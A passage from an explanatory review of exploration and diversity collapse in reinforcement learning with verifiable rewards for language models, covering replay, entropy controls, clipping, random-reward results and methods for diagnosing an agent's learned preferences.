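
1/2 − probability of B

As B becomes rarer, this push gets stronger, while the ordinary update's push shrinks toward zero. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, a stored method's probability never falls below some positive value.

In the 3-billion-parameter model, adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 28 percentage points and diversity by 0.13. Adding replay to MaxRL raised the share solved by 15 points and diversity by 0.09. Some of the benefit comes from replaying any past success. In the smallest model, storing only the first mode found for each problem gave 58% of the gain in diversity.

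Replay can preserve only what the model has already found, and it needs a checker that can distinguish between methods. Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so every correct derivation counts as the same method. On four such benchmarks, adding replay to MaxRL made little difference.

### Which opening moves disappear

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) looked for the point in an answer where variety disappears. They used Countdown because a program can list every solution to a problem. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older policy-gradient method. At several stages of training, they sampled 320 answers to each of 150 test problems.

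| Training step | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The comparison starts at step 50 because fewer than 3% of the untrained model's answers were in the required format. Part of the decline comes from problems that the model stopped solving altogether. On the 58 problems it solved at both step 50 and step 275, the share of solutions it found still fell from 56% to 29%.

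Zhou and Li then took valid solutions written by a program and measured the probability the model assigned to each token before and after training. The average drop per token was 16 times as large before the first arithmetic operation as after it, so training had mainly changed how the model began its solutions. A second model trained with GRPO showed the same pattern, with a ratio of 11.

A school mathematics problem illustrates the effect. Henry bakes 15 more cookies than he intended, drops 5 and has 110 left. He had intended to bake twice as many as last year. How many did he bake last year? One can work backwards: 110 + 5 = 115, then 115 − 15 = 100, then 100 ÷ 2 = 50. Qwen2.5-7B did this in 10 of its 59 correct answers. A version of the same model trained with RLVR never worked backwards in 64 attempts and set up an equation in 53 of them.

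The pattern extends beyond these ten answers to one problem, which are weak evidence by themselves. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the entropy of the first calculation was 30% lower after RLVR in the 7-billion-parameter model and 41% lower in a 14-billion-parameter one.

RLVR doesn't always have this effect. OLMo-3, another open model, went through two other kinds of training before RLVR, and the entropy of its first calculation stayed close to its earlier level. After RLVR it still worked backwards in 6 of 64 attempts at the cookie problem. OLMo-3 differs from the Qwen models in many ways, so the comparison can't show which part of its training preserved the variety.

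### When accuracy collapses too

The models in these comparisons mostly became narrower as they became more accurate. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that narrowing can eventually destroy accuracy. They define a strategy as a set of answers that training updates tend to reinforce or suppress together. On a standard mathematics benchmark, these sets roughly matched the solution methods a person would recognise.

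By their Theorem 1, training with GRPO or either of two variants, DAPO and GSPO, will with high probability concentrate almost all of a model's answers to a problem on a single strategy. The theorem assumes that accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 100%, and that the learning rate, the clipping limit (which restricts each update) and the length of answers differ greatly in scale. With a learning rate of one in a million, for instance, answers must be much longer than 100 tokens and much shorter than a million.

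The proof also requires strategies to differ in "fitness", the combined push they receive from updates on all the training problems. It doesn't cover an exact tie like the one between methods A and B. But two methods that earn the same reward on one problem can still differ in fitness if one is useful on many other problems. The model can therefore come to use a correct but specialised method less, even if it starts out using it as often as the more widely useful one.

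Theorem 2 states that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to reach a given accuracy. Huang and colleagues conclude that concentration must eventually push the number of strategies below this minimum and reduce accuracy. This part of the argument is less convincing, since a model could in principle solve each problem with one reliable strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to doing that on the colouring problems, although a ModeBench mode is not the same as a strategy in this theory. The theorem also excludes tests with few possible answers, such as the four-choice science test GPQA, where concentration need not reduce accuracy.

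In their experiments on competition problems from AIME 2026, GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and two versions of GRPO with an added penalty for drifting from a reference model all improved for a while and then suddenly lost accuracy. Huang and colleagues offer a warning index that a developer can compute during training:

‖Σ v‖² / Σ ‖v‖²

Here v is the direction in which reinforcing one answer would push the model's output scores, and the sums run over the answers in a group. The index is 1 when the directions are unrelated and equals the group size when they are identical. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above the level in models before RLVR. In a GRPO run, the index passed this threshold early in training, before accuracy collapsed. It can therefore signal a change in the model, but it doesn't predict when accuracy will fall.

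Mesh Learning, a remedy for this crowding out, has two parts. Another language model writes four hints for each training problem, each suggesting a different method. A penalty holds back any strategy whose correct answers are gaining probability faster than those of other strategies. With Mesh Learning, Qwen3-4B averaged 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for the best standard method, a difference of about four problems out of 30. GRPO with the hints alone stayed at 43.3%, so the penalty seems to matter more than the hints.

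### Success over many attempts

Researchers often judge what a model can still do by giving it many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

This measure, called pass@k, can fall while single-attempt accuracy rises. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 50% to 90% but lowers it on another from 1% to 0.1%. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from about 26% to 45%. Over 256 attempts, the chance of solving the second problem at least once drops from 92% to 23%, so average pass@256 across the two problems falls from 96% to 61%.

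Yue and colleagues (2025) took falling pass@k at large k as evidence that RLVR does not give a model new reasoning abilities. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, arguing that continued training on problems the model can already solve hides real gains elsewhere.

A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it within 256, so more training on that problem can't improve pass@256. Standard RLVR keeps training on it anyway, which further narrows the range of the model's answers. Since the model becomes more reliable on this problem, the drop in pass@256 presumably comes from other problems that the same network has to solve.

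Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model could solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it could no longer solve a larger number that the original model could.

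In another experiment, the model trained only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. A model normally learns nothing from such problems in group-relative training, so each wrong answer was given a reward of −1, which pushed the model away from those answers. On the harder benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the original model's level.

Some of the apparent gains and losses could be luck. If a problem goes from no successes in 256 attempts to one in the next 256, its success rate may not have changed, because a single success is equally likely to fall in either half when the rate is constant. A rise from zero to five is stronger evidence of a change, because at a constant rate all five successes would fall in the second half only about 3% of the time. The results also come from one training set and one run per method.

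As Yuan and colleagues argue, a model can be learning even while its total falls, but the losses still affect anyone who uses the final model. In Zhou and Li's Countdown run, the model at step 275 solved none of the problems it had missed at step 50, even with 320 attempts at each.

Stopping training earlier avoids some of the damage. On one university-level science and mathematics benchmark, the original model had a pass@256 of 80.9%. A model trained for 20 passes scored 77.9%, and one stopped after five scored 79.4%. Stopping early lowered accuracy on a single attempt from 38.9% to 36.0%, still well above the original model's 24.4%.

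### Harmless narrowing and lost ability

Narrowing did no harm on the cookie problem, since the trained model still found the answer. A missing method matters more when the usual one stops working. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this by removing one option, such as a colour or an ingredient, from a task after the model had answered, then checking whether any of four correct answers still worked. Adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised the chance that at least one did by about 20 percentage points in the colouring task and 10 in the ingredient task, but by only 0.1 in the equation task.

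Zhou and Li found that their Countdown model could still carry out methods it had stopped using. They identified 28 openings that the model used at step 50 but not in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied one of these openings, such as "Let me try: 4 *", the step-275 model completed a valid solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the step-50 model.

Someone who can only ask the model for answers may still be unable to access an ability it doesn't use. The model had stopped solving 33 problems between the two steps, and it solved none of them even with 2,048 attempts at each. When Zhou and Li inserted a workable opening into its failed answers to these problems, it reached a valid solution about 18% of the time. They could insert these openings only because a program had already worked out which ones led to a solution.

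Using an earlier version of the model can recover some of the lost variety. Taking 32 attempts from step 50 and 32 from step 275 raised the share of solutions found from 11% to 21%, but lowered average accuracy from 28% to 16%. Blending some of the later model's layers with their step-50 weights raised the share to 15% with no loss of accuracy.

A model with low diversity can still solve problems. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the equation task with MaxRL, using one seed. The share of problems it solved within eight attempts rose from 23% to 37% and then fell to zero, and none of its 4,096 answers in the final test was correct. The same model trained with replay solved 74% of the problems within eight attempts, although its diversity was only 0.017.

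## Settings that control exploration in language-model training

In RLVR, developers can influence how often a language model tries unusual answers, even though it has no ε. They can make its sampling more random, reward it for staying varied, penalise it for moving away from its starting point, or limit how far one batch of answers can change a token's probability. Most researchers studying these controls track policy entropy, averaged over the tokens in the model's answers, because it usually falls towards zero during training. Higher entropy may not mean that the model is trying more useful alternatives.

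### Temperature, entropy bonus and divergence penalty

Sampling temperature works much as it does in Boltzmann exploration. A token with probability p at a temperature of 1 gets a probability proportional to p^(1/τ) at temperature τ. Suppose three tokens could come next, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Raising τ to 1.5 increases the rarest token's probability to 3.9%, and lowering τ to 0.5 reduces it to about 0.01%. The chance that at least one of eight answers uses this token is 27% at τ = 1.5, 8% at τ = 1 and 0.1% at τ = 0.5. A high temperature makes rare tokens more likely whether or not they are useful, so it also adds mistakes.

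A related setting, top-p, can remove rare tokens altogether. With a top-p of 0.95, the model samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. In the example, the two most likely tokens add up to 99%, so the model never samples the third and training cannot reinforce it.

An entropy bonus acts on the update instead of the sampling. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, derive how entropy H responds to a small increase in one token's score:

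p × (−ln p − H)

This is positive for any token with a probability below e^(−H), so the bonus pushes up all such tokens, whether or not they lead to correct answers. It pushes very rare tokens only weakly. In the example, it pushes the 9% token more than four times as strongly as the 1% token.

The weight on the entropy bonus is hard to set. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy steady but gave no better results than the other methods. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also tried 0.01, and entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps. Average accuracy was still higher than with plain GRPO,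 at 47.8% against 45.5%. But the share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved within 32 attempts fell from 59.8% to 50.1%, so the added randomness did not help it find more solutions.

*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage, after finding that rare solutions tend to appear where entropy is high.

A divergence penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. With a weight of β on the penalty, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

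starting probability × exp(reward/β)

Two correct answers that start at 3% and 1% therefore keep their 3-to-1 ratio. The penalty stops the more common answer from crowding out the rarer one, but doesn't make them more equal. In Cui and colleagues' tests, it stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy. Such penalties also failed to prevent the eventual loss of accuracy in Huang and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section.

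### Clipping limits

Developers often make several updates from one batch of answers. To keep these updates from changing the model too much, PPO and GRPO divide each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, training stops pushing a token's probability up once this ratio passes 1.2, and stops pushing it down once the ratio drops below 0.8.

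| Probability at the start of the batch | Upward push stops at (limit 1.2) | Upward push stops at (limit 1.28) | Downward push stops at (limit 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | never | never | 0.72 |

The same ratio lets a common token gain far more probability than a rare one. In one batch, a token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1, but a token with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. The limits reset with each batch, so a rare token can still become common. If it reached the upper limit every time, it would climb from 0.01 to 0.5 in 22 batches.

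DAPO, a training method from 2025, raises only the upper limit, typically to 1.28. This change, known as Clip-Higher, shortens the climb to 16 batches. It helps only tokens that the model has sampled in a successful answer.

Xu and colleagues measured why the two limits have different effects. Updates that the upper limit blocks would mostly have raised entropy, and updates that the lower limit blocks would mostly have reduced it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion through theory and experiments. (The names are confusing: "clip-high" means clipping at the upper limit, which Clip-Higher makes less frequent.)

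However, clipping cannot be the only reason that entropy falls. Xu and colleagues also trained with a single update per batch, so the ratio could not reach a limit. Entropy still dropped sharply from about 0.25 within 50 steps and soon approached zero, much as it did with eight updates per batch. Luo and colleagues point out that Clip-Higher is largely inactive in this kind of training.

According to *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), DAPO's developers reported that it beat R1-Zero, an earlier reasoning model, on AIME with half as many training steps, and that their plain GRPO run scored far lower and collapsed. DAPO also changed how it selected problems and averaged updates, so the result does not show how much the clipping limit contributed.

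Tests of Clip-Higher alone give mixed results. Xu and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy from 45.5% to 49.8% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics. Cui and colleagues found smaller gains, from 38.6% to 38.8% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 47.2% in a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 84.2% to 77.2%.

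### Why entropy falls as scores rise

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families on mathematics and coding, without an entropy bonus or divergence penalty. Entropy and accuracy changed together, mostly at the start. In the first 200 of 2,400 steps, the models used up 73% of the entropy they would lose and made 76% of their gains in accuracy. The relation fitted a simple curve:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

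where R is accuracy, H is entropy, and a and b depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a. After fitting the curve to only the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues could predict accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about 1 percentage point.

The curve describes how training usually goes and does not prove that lower entropy causes higher accuracy. Entropy and accuracy each change steadily in one direction during a run, so a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit them well even if something else causes both changes. Cui and colleagues note that other researchers have seen different patterns with other models or with data from outside the current policy.

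Their explanation for the fall in entropy comes from the policy-gradient update. For a small step size η, the change in entropy is approximately

−η × Cov(ln π(a), π(a) × A(a))

where π(a) is the probability of option a and A(a) is its advantage. Entropy falls when the options that training reinforces are already the likely ones, and rises when training reinforces unlikely ones.

In the previous section's worked step, entropy rises because the update takes probability from the most likely option, which is wrong. Methods A and B start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong answer has 0.5. The covariance is about −0.06, so with a step size of 1 the formula predicts that entropy will rise by 0.06. The actual rise is 0.04, from 1.03 to 1.07. A's share of the correct answers also grows, from 60% to 61%, so total entropy can rise while the model narrows its range of correct methods.

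In a GRPO run with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive and closely followed the fall in entropy. A few tokens had an extreme influence. The top 0.02% had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Cui and colleagues designed two interventions that target these extremes:

- Clip-Cov picks a few high-covariance tokens at random, about 0.02% of all tokens, and leaves them out of the update.
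- KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance, which were the top 0.2% in the 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% in the 32-billion-parameter one.

| Method | Average accuracy, 7 billion parameters | Average accuracy, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

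Once GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. The gains also show that the ceiling b − a is specific to the training method and is not a fixed limit on the model.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models whose entropy collapses more severely are also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right.

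### Random rewards that raised scores

The covariance account assumes that rewards carry information about which answers are correct. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, removed that information by giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. After GRPO training on these rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 21.4 percentage points higher on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, and rewarding only particular wrong answers added 24.1.

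Before training, the model already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 percentage points to overall accuracy, roughly half of the total gain.

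Shao and colleagues tested the habit's effect directly by making models begin their answers with a promise to use Python. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which never wrote code on its own, from 36.8% to 15.2%. Random rewards likewise did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, since amplifying a habit helps only if the habit is a good one.

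Amplification under random rewards is harder to explain. Under GRPO, each answer is then as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one of the same size, so the updates should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance. The table of limits above suggests how. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, so clipping never blocks increases in its probability, but it still blocks decreases below 0.72. A token with probability 0.01 can reach either limit. Clipping therefore favours what the model already tends to do.

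When clipping was removed, in any of three ways, no run reproduced the steady rise in code use and accuracy within 650 steps. Further runs without clipping improved or got worse depending on the seed. These results support the explanation that clipping causes the rise, but they also show that a single run with random rewards can improve by luck.

Later work challenges this reading. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether the bias from clipping gives the model a meaningful learning signal, and cites experiments by others in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, gives two rival explanations for the gains from random rewards. The first is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given 60% of a problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500,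 compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a fresh set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The second explanation is that stronger models can improve under random rewards for reasons unrelated to clipping, whose bias is too small to matter. Gains in some models outside the Qwen family support this view.

The review leaves the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Each explanation could also account for part of the gain. Memorised problems would explain why scores on an old test rose so much, but not why removing clipping stopped the steady increase in code. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, fit the concern about memorisation. True rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

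### What a single entropy figure leaves out

A single measure of a model's randomness may be a poor guide to its ability if training can amplify one habit without improving the model's reasoning. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) tested this in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* by training Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with six methods on the same 8,000 problems. The methods were GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, EP-GRPO (which uses entropy to adjust advantages) and GTPO (which controls how much entropy grows when training lowers the probability of a confident answer). They trained each model with each method using one seed and one pass through the problems.

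The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, the share of MATH-500 problems solved within 64 attempts (pass@64), and how much of the untrained model's variety of correct methods remained.

| Method | 3B accuracy | 3B pass@64 | 3B variety kept | 7B accuracy | 7B pass@64 | 7B variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.1% | 92.8% | 100% | 19.5% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 24.4% | 93.0% | 94.2% | 31.7% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
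| DAPO | 24.4% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 33.4% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8% | 93.2% | 96.0% | 28.6% | not reported | 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 23.4% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 35.7% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 22.8% | 93.2% | 99.9% | 31.0% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 24.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% | 31.4% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

Entropy did not predict which method would be most accurate. GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its models solved 61% and 71% of MATH-500 at the first attempt. In the smaller model, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy and ended with one of the lowest entropies. KL-Cov kept more entropy and was less accurate in that model, but it had the highest average accuracy in the larger one.

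Yu and colleagues explain this by splitting the entropy of complete answers into parts. If p is the chance of a correct answer, and every correct answer also has valid reasoning, total entropy is the sum of:

- uncertainty about whether the answer will be right or wrong
- (1 − p) × variety among failed answers
- p × variety of distinct correct methods
- p × variety of wording within each method

Two different models can therefore have the same entropy. Suppose one model is always right and uses each of two methods half the time, with fixed wording for each. Another gives one particular correct answer half the time and one particular wrong answer the other half. Both have an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. An increase in entropy would be harmless if it came from more varied wording, useful if it came from new correct methods, and unhelpful if it came from new kinds of errors.

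Failed answers had a higher average entropy per token than correct ones in all 12 trained models. This could have been due to differences between the problems that models fail and those they solve, so Yu and colleagues also compared failed and correct answers to the same questions. Failed answers again had higher entropy in every model, and the difference was statistically clear in ten. Some of the entropy that a training method preserves may therefore come from failed answers.

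The variety of correct methods fell in every trained model. Variety predicted success over many attempts better than entropy did. Among the five larger models with a reported pass@64, ranking by variety gave the same order as ranking by score, a match that would occur by chance once in 120 orderings. The relation was weaker but still positive in the smaller models. It did not hold for accuracy on a single attempt, since EP-GRPO kept the most variety at both sizes but never had the highest accuracy.

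Cui and colleagues' covariance formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between saved versions of the models. But it cannot be used to determine whether the lost entropy came from errors or from useful methods.

The comparison ran each method with only one seed, so it can't show how much two runs of the same method would differ, and a gap between methods could be luck. Two of the five tests have only 30 problems each, so one extra correct answer on either adds 0.7 points to a model's average. KL-Cov and GRPO differ by only 1.1 points in the smaller model. Noise could also hide a real link between entropy and accuracy, so the results show only that the link is unreliable in single runs.

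One run, the larger model trained with Clip-Cov, failed completely between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0.2%, and its answers grew until they hit the length limit. The table uses the version from step 3,600. Clip-Cov had worked well at this size in Cui and colleagues' tests. One seed is too few to tell whether such failures are rare or common under these settings.

The measurements also have limits. A language model judged whether the reasoning was valid, the analysis of methods covered only some of the problems, and Yu and colleagues did not measure variety of wording. Training also used a top-p of 0.95, so none of the six methods could try the least likely tokens.

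### Rising, falling and oscillating entropy

In plain GRPO, entropy drops early and stays low, so training has a falling exploration schedule that nobody set. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, control the schedule by changing the clipping limits during training. They point out that Clip-Higher gives extra room to common tokens as well as rare ones. Their limits are wider for rare tokens and narrower for common ones. Widening the upper limit for rare tokens raises entropy. Widening the lower limit reduces entropy, because training can then further lower the probability of rare tokens in wrong answers.

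They compared three schedules:

- Rise then fall: entropy goes up in the first half of training and down in the second.
- Fall, rise, fall: entropy first drops as usual, and the program raises it before it collapses, then lets it fall again.
- Oscillation: the program starts raising entropy when it falls to 20% of its initial level, and starts lowering it when it passes a ceiling that comes down over time.

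Averaging their results over six mathematics tests gives:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-4-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.4% | 46.7% | 52.6% |
| Clip-Higher | 53.6% | 47.8% | not tested |
| Rise then fall | 56.1% | 47.4% | 56.4% |
| Fall, rise, fall | 53.9% | 47.9% | 55.3% |
| Oscillation | 55.1% | 48.4% | 53.9% |

All three schedules beat plain GRPO on average, but the best one depends on the model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the differences were small, and Clip-Higher did slightly better than one of the three. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the three schedules earned less reward than the other methods early in training and more later, so stopping the runs early would have changed the ranking.

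Timing within a schedule also matters. Chen and colleagues varied the length of the first phase from 30% to 60% of training and got the best results at 50%. With a shorter first phase, entropy began to fall before it had risen far enough, and with a longer one, the model had to settle too quickly afterwards.

Another approach holds entropy near a target. In Luo and colleagues' method, whenever average entropy falls below 0.3, the program gives 10% more weight to the rarest tenth of tokens in successful answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 5,000 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 peaked at around step 1,000 with GRPO but kept rising with the target. Final accuracy with the target was 44.2% on the 2024 problems and 23.8% on the 2025 ones, compared with 37.1% and 17.7% with GRPO.

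Such a small correction can work because the collapse sustains itself. As the model samples rare tokens less often, training has fewer chances to reinforce them. Rising entropy also sustains itself, so the target is necessary. Without it, an extra weight of 5% or more kept raising entropy, and the model explored too much.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained one model using only the updates that raise entropy and another using only those that lower it. The first model's outputs stayed varied, but it earned less reward. The second improved quickly at first, then lost the variety it needed to keep exploring. The researchers' own method uses both kinds of update and shifts weight between them according to how fast entropy is falling.

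Xu and colleagues balance the two kinds of update so that their effects on entropy roughly cancel. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy from 45.5% with ordinary GRPO to 52.4%. But two-thirds of the gain came from switching to one update per batch with a higher learning rate, which raised accuracy to 50.1% even though entropy still collapsed. Part of an entropy-preserving method's advantage may therefore come from other changes made at the same time.

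### Which results extend beyond Qwen

Most of these experiments used Qwen models, and the random-reward results show that findings on Qwen may not apply to other models. Shao and colleagues also tested two published training methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's most common answer and one that trains on a single problem. Both consistently improved Qwen models but often failed to improve others.

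Cui and colleagues have the broadest evidence. They found the early fall in entropy, and its relation to accuracy, in Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek models, but they tested Clip-Cov and KL-Cov only on Qwen2.5. The evidence for Xu and colleagues' balancing method and Luo and colleagues' entropy target also comes only from Qwen models or models built on them, and Yu and colleagues' comparison covers only one model family.

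Chen and colleagues also tested their schedules on a model from another family, Microsoft's Phi-4-14B. All three schedules had a higher average score than GRPO after 200 steps, although the "fall, rise, fall" schedule scored lower on one of the six tests. They did not compare the schedules with Clip-Higher on that model, so the result is better evidence for controlling entropy in general than for their particular method.

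## How to test whether exploration caused a learned preference

Several of the language-model comparisons above changed more than one setting at once, so it is hard to tell which change produced the result. It is similarly hard to tell why a single trained agent prefers option A to option B. A may be better, the exploration settings may have favoured A, B may have happened to give low rewards early in training, or the code may have a bug.

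To separate these explanations, an investigator can first measure the trained agent to check whether the rewards justify its preference. The investigator can then retrain the agent with one thing changed at a time to find what caused the preference.

### Record every choice and its probability

The program should log each choice as the agent makes it, with the situation, the option, the reward, whether the choice was exploratory, and the probability of that option at that moment. Under epsilon-greedy with exploration weights, the probability of option i is

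ε × w_i / Σ_j w_j, plus 1 − ε if i has the highest estimate

With 15 options, ε = 0.1 and a weight of 3 on one option, the agent has a 1.8% chance of selecting that option when it doesn't look best. Each of the others has a 0.6% chance under the same condition. These probabilities are hard to reconstruct later because they depend on estimates that have since changed.

Counting how often the agent tries each option at each stage of training shows when an option dropped out of use, but not why, since an agent should also avoid an option that really is worse. The exploratory picks are more informative because under epsilon-greedy they don't depend on the agent's estimates. In the first section's example of 2,500 exploratory picks, the option with weight 3 should get about 441, with a standard deviation of 19, so a count of 520 would point to a fault in the program.

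### Switch exploration and learning off

An agent's choices during training reflect both its preference and its exploration. Suppose ε is 0.5 and exploration chooses between two options with weights of 3 and 1. The agent takes the heavier option 37.5% of the time even if it prefers the other one. To see the preference alone, the investigator has to switch off both exploration and learning, since learning could change the preference during the test. In *An Empirical Study of Model-Free Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2021) describes a test of this kind, in which the agent learns for a set number of steps and the researcher then measures the total reward its fixed policy earns.

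It also helps to record the difference between the estimates. A greedy agent always takes option A whether A's estimate is higher by 0.5 or by 0.001, but a difference of 0.001 could easily disappear in another run.

This test shows what the agent prefers but not where the preference came from. It can also mislead if the agent will keep exploring in use, as the cautious route beside the cliff showed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running experiments, lists a related error that is common in the field, measuring performance in separate test episodes and then drawing conclusions about performance during learning.

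### Re-estimate every option from fresh samples

Nie and colleagues showed that an agent's own averages tend to be too low for the options it neglected. The investigator can get averages without this bias by trying every option the same number of times, fixed in advance, and can then compare them with the agent's estimates.

In the earlier two-option example, a locked-in agent estimated the value of one option at 0, although it pays 0.6 on average. Twenty fresh samples would average about 0.6, give or take 0.11, which is enough to show that the estimate is wrong. Showing that this option is better than the other, which always pays 1/2, takes more data. About 200 samples would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level.

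| Fresh samples | Agent's estimates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | Agree with the samples | The rewards justify the preference |
| B is better | Too low for B | The agent stopped trying B too soon, or its model values B badly |
| B is better | Correct for reward plus a bonus, or for behaviour that includes exploration | Exploration changed what the agent maximises |
| A and B are equal | Roughly equal | The agent has settled on one of several equally good options |

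In longer tasks, the value of an action also depends on what the agent does next. The investigator can put the agent in a chosen situation, force the action once, let the frozen policy continue, and record the total discounted reward. To check the accuracy of a SARSA agent's estimates, the investigator should leave exploration on, because those estimates include the effects of exploration. If other agents are present, the investigator must also decide whether to let them respond, as the rival could in the forced price-cut test.

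### When only old logs are available

Sometimes nobody can take fresh samples, for instance because the agent ran on a live website. Importance weighting can then correct for the agent's uneven choices. It divides each reward by the probability with which the agent picked that option, so rare picks count for more. The estimated value of option a after T steps is

(1/T) × Σ r_t / p_t(a), summed over the steps at which the agent chose a

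where p_t(a) is the logged probability. To value a whole policy instead of one option, the sum runs over all steps and multiplies each reward by the probability that the policy would have made the same choice.

In a two-step example, option B gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its true value is 0.5. The agent always tries B at step 1. At step 2, it tries B again with probability 0.9 if the first reward was 1, and 0.1 if it was 0.

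| Step 1 | Step 2 | Chance | Plain average for B | Weighted estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B pays 1 | B pays 1 | 22.5% | 1 | 1.06 |
| B pays 1 | B pays 0 | 22.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B pays 1 | Agent avoids B | 5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| B pays 0 | B pays 1 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 5 |
| B pays 0 | B pays 0 | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |
| B pays 0 | Agent avoids B | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| | | Mean | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Over many logs, the plain average is too low on average and the weighted estimate is correct. But the weighted estimate can be far off for any single log. A quarter of its mean comes from one unlikely case, in which the estimate is 5 for an option whose reward never exceeds 1.

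Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, found the same pattern in a much larger simulation. Two options had identical payoffs. The experiment chose evenly between them for the first half, then gave 90% of the remaining tries to whichever was ahead. Plain averages were too low. Weighted estimates were correct on average but did not follow a bell curve, so ordinary confidence intervals would be wrong. They correct this by adding a second set of weights that stabilizes the variance.

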